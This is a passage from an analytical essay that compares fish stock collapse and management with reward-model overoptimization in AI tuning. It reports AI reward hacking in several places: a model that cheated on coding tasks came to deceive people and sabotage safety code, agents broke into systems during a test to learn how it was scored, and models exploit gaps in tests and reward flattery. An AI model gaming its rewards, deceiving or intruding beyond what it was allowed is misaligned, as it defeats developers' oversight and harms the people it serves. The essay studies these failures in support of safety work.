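At 500,000 tonnes, the two versions are almost identical, so managers could not detect the effect until the stock was already small. At 25,000 tonnes and a harvest rate of 10%, the stock would grow in one version and shrink in the other.

*Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* (Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2022) reports this pattern in the cod of St Pierre Bank, off southern Newfoundland. Four models fitted the data almost equally well until the mid-1970s. Once there were enough data from when the stock was small, the two models that allowed an Allee effect fitted much better. Their estimated threshold for the effect was about 45% of the largest recorded spawning biomass, or nearly 90,000 tonnes. This estimate is uncertain, because halving the allowed range of the models' parameters lowered it to about 63,000 tonnes.

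Canada closed the 3Ps cod fishery for only three years, from 1994 to 1996, and catches then quickly returned to their 1980s level. Fagan reported in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (November 2026) that attempts to rebuild the stock had not worked.

Scientists disagree about how often fish populations fail to recover after a collapse. Hutchings and Reynolds (2004), in *Marine Fish Population Collapses*, examined more than 230 populations and found that most changed little in the 15 years after a collapse. *Influence of population decline, fishing, and spawner variability*, an analysis of 90 populations, found that recovery was more likely when fishing decreased. But among populations where fishing had decreased, the remaining harvest rate did not predict recovery.

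Hilborn and colleagues tested a larger set of depleted stocks for depensation, including more than 100 that had fallen below 20% of their recorded peak. Fewer stocks showed it than chance alone would produce, though the analysis could not rule it out at very low abundance. They also cite an objection that early studies ended too soon and did not check whether fishing had fallen far enough. In later work they describe, stocks generally recovered within 20 years once harvest rates fell to the MSY level. They also offer another explanation for apparent Allee effects, which is that a change in the ocean can reduce the number of young fish and so shrink the stock, making it look as if the small stock caused the shortage.

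Most stocks can probably recover if fishing falls far enough, but cod may be an exception. *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts* found that 88% of 77 stocks had moderate to high potential to recover without fishing, but that some cod stocks had a limited capacity for growth. According to *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, the natural death rate of northern cod doubled in the 1990s and stayed high for more than a decade. Unreported catches may account for some of that increase.

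Wolf and colleagues found that a damaged AI policy can also fail to recover if developers continue training it with a better reward model. But developers can restart from the original policy, whereas fisheries managers have no saved copy of the stock.

Damage from tuning can also spread to other behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage code for safety research. A developer who repairs only the original fault may miss the other damage. Atlantic herring are a possible parallel. Their spawning biomass recovered in the early 2000s from a collapse in the 1970s, but *The Once and Future Fish* found no recovery in effective population size, a genetic measure, in the two populations sampled since then.

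### Optimizers that find the errors

Optimizing against a reward model pushes a policy toward the reward model's mistakes, even without any intent to cheat, whereas fish do not look for mistakes in a stock assessment. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a flaw that earns it 2 extra points, and all the others score the same. By the formula given earlier for tuning with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy produces the flawed response about 1.5% of the time when β is 0.4, but 69% of the time when β is 0.2.

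Heavy tuning can make a model's worst errors common, and the typical size of its errors is a poor guide to the size of the worst ones. This weakens the case for copying fisheries margins based on σ, the typical size of an assessment's error, and strengthens the case for checking the tuned policy's own responses.

Best-of-n sampling exploits errors only by selection. It has no goals of its own, so it is not adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. An agent that can plan may go further. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable models exploit their scoring in more sophisticated ways. A margin that worked for one model may therefore be too small for its successor.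 Developers who deliberately overtune a copy to find errors also need to isolate it securely, because a model can do harm before release.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* makes a related objection, that many other fields deal with accidents or natural events, while AI developers often face an adversary, either a person misusing a model or an agent taking undesired actions. The article recommends cybersecurity as a better source of lessons. But fisheries also have adversaries, because some crews hide part of their catch. For capable agents, fisheries' experience with inspection and false reporting may be more useful than their methods for estimating fish numbers.

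### Facts and preferences

A fish stock has a definite biomass, even if nobody can count it, but people's preferences may have no single true value to estimate. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to a question and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model trained on their pooled choices scores short answers about 0.4 points higher. If the original policy produces both equally often, ideal tuning with β = 0.1 makes 98% of answers short. The reward model is accurate for the group as a whole, but the 40% who prefer long answers now rarely get them. Collecting more labels would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same split.

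Environmental managers face such conflicts too. Chapman and colleagues describe the Tallapoosa River in the United States, where managers spent nearly a decade adjusting the flow of water from a dam, and the best way to balance wildlife habitat and recreation is still controversial. But stock assessors can at least estimate the number of fish separately from deciding how many to catch. Human ratings mix the two kinds of question, because people often reward what they believe will lead to a good result as well as the result itself. Marklund and colleagues warned about this confusion of means and ends.

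The system may also change what people prefer. If a year of flattering answers taught users to expect flattery, new judges might mark down older, plainer answers. A retrospective analysis would then make the model appear to have improved. Developers can reduce this risk by including judges who have not used the system and by periodically asking the same people to rate a fixed set of answers.

The advice to collect fresh measurements still holds for errors of fact, such as invented citations, but when people disagree about what they prefer, fresh labels do not settle whose judgment should count. Chapman and colleagues note that some methods can optimize for several conflicting goals, but that somebody must still decide which ones to include.

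### Repeating the experiment

No one can rerun the 1980s with a lower quota to see whether it would have saved the northern cod. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) explains that ecologists use simulations partly because such experiments on real populations would often be impossible or unethical. AI developers, however, can train the same model several times with different rewards or stopping points, and can often get new labels within days.

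Simulation testing is more convincing in AI than in fisheries, because fisheries scientists have to simulate the fish, the surveys and the fleet, whereas AI developers can run their real training procedure and simulate only the human judgments. The advice of Ludwig and colleagues to act before scientists agree also applies less strongly to AI, since a few weeks of experiments might resolve a disagreement about tuning. It still applies to effects that take years to appear, such as users' growing dependence on a system.

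Chapman and colleagues warn that an agent trained in a single simulated environment often learns details as small as the units of measurement, and fails when they change. Repeating the same test would not reveal this problem, but varying the environment might.

New labels also allow only a little more optimization. Under the rule proposed by Aouad and colleagues, doubling the number of comparisons raises the suitable divergence budget by log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many comparisons the developer already has. In best-of-n sampling, that allows roughly twice as many draws. A developer who wants to go from 100 draws to 100,000 would need about a thousand times as many comparisons.

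### Parameters with and without a meaning

The Schaefer model has two main parameters, and biologists can judge whether their values are plausible. For example, anyone who knew how fast cod populations grow could see that the Canadian government's 1992 recovery forecast was unrealistic. A reward model may have billions of parameters, and no one can check their values this way.

Simple models may be unable to represent what matters. The Schaefer model has no Allee effect, so it cannot predict one, however much data is available. A reward model can represent far more complicated patterns, but it can also contain errors that appear only in rare responses.

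Meaningful parameters do not guarantee good decisions either, since the model with the better forecasts can still lead to overfishing, as with Models A and B earlier. Boettiger showed that updating can lead a manager into this mistake. In one simulation, the manager began with 99% confidence in a model that forecast poorly but gave the right catches. One round of updating shifted almost all of that confidence to a second model, whose growth curve peaked at too small a stock size. Later observations reinforced the mistake because the stock and the catches matched the second model's predictions. In another simulation, involving striped bass and cormorants, following the model with better forecasts achieved only 38% of the best possible result.

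Fisheries scientists can explain the first failure by comparing where the curves peak, but developers usually don't know which internal feature of a reward model matters for the decision. They therefore have even more reason than fisheries managers to judge a model by the policies it produces rather than by its accuracy on old preference comparisons.

### Competition between developers

Fleets that share a stock can overfish it even when everyone knows its size and growth rate. In the Schaefer model, a fleet with harvest rate h has a steady catch of hK(1 − (h + H)/r), where H is the combined rate of the other fleets. Its own catch is largest when h = (r − H)/2. If N identical fleets all follow this rule, each settles at a rate of r/(N + 1). For the stock with an r of 0.4, the results are:

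| Number of fleets | Combined harvest rate | Biomass (tonnes) | Total yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 333,000 | 89,000 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 167,000 | 56,000 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 91,000 | 33,000 |

A better stock assessment would not solve this problem. The fleets need an agreement, which the countries that catch mackerel still lack.

Fishing boats deplete a shared stock, but one AI developer's tuning does not make another's reward model less accurate. A developer who overoptimizes mainly damages its own product. Competition encourages restraint if users notice the damage, but if users like something the reward model overrates, such as flattery, competition encourages developers to produce more of it. Pressure to release quickly could also leave less time for independent checks. These effects are plausible inferences, and their size is unknown.

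Developers do share some resources that they can use up. For example, once several companies have tuned their models on a public test, it no longer provides an independent check for anyone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes governing AI as a commons and replacing optimizing with satisficing, or accepting a result that is good enough. It also suggests caps on energy and material use, which could limit the industry's environmental damage but would not prevent overoptimization. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, overoptimization ruined even a small model.

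### Rewards from tests and proofs

When a program checks the answer, there is no learned reward model whose errors a developer must estimate, so ensembles and rules for matching the divergence budget to the number of human comparisons are of little use. But the check may still be incomplete, because, as Rogero points out, passing a set of tests is only a proxy for working code.

A pass-or-fail test differs from a score because it rates all passing programs equally, so drawing more programs from a model does not change the share of passing programs that are correct. If 30% of the model's programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass, that share is about 97%. On a harder task, where only 0.1% are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, it is just 9%. In best-of-n sampling, the danger therefore comes from the difficulty of the task rather than the number of draws. Reinforcement learning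 is riskier because it can make the model more likely to use a trick that passes many different tests.

Formal proofs leave a smaller gap between what is checked and what is intended, because a computer can verify every step. People must still make sure that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant to solve.

Maier and colleagues argue that even a perfect objective would not guarantee the intended behaviour. The model may be unable to represent the best policy, it learns from a limited number of examples, and training may not find the best parameters. These errors may do no more than make the model less capable than its developers wanted. A gap in the tests is more worrying, because training rewards the model for exploiting it. Stopping rules and tests kept out of training therefore remain useful, particularly if people also read a sample of the programs that pass.
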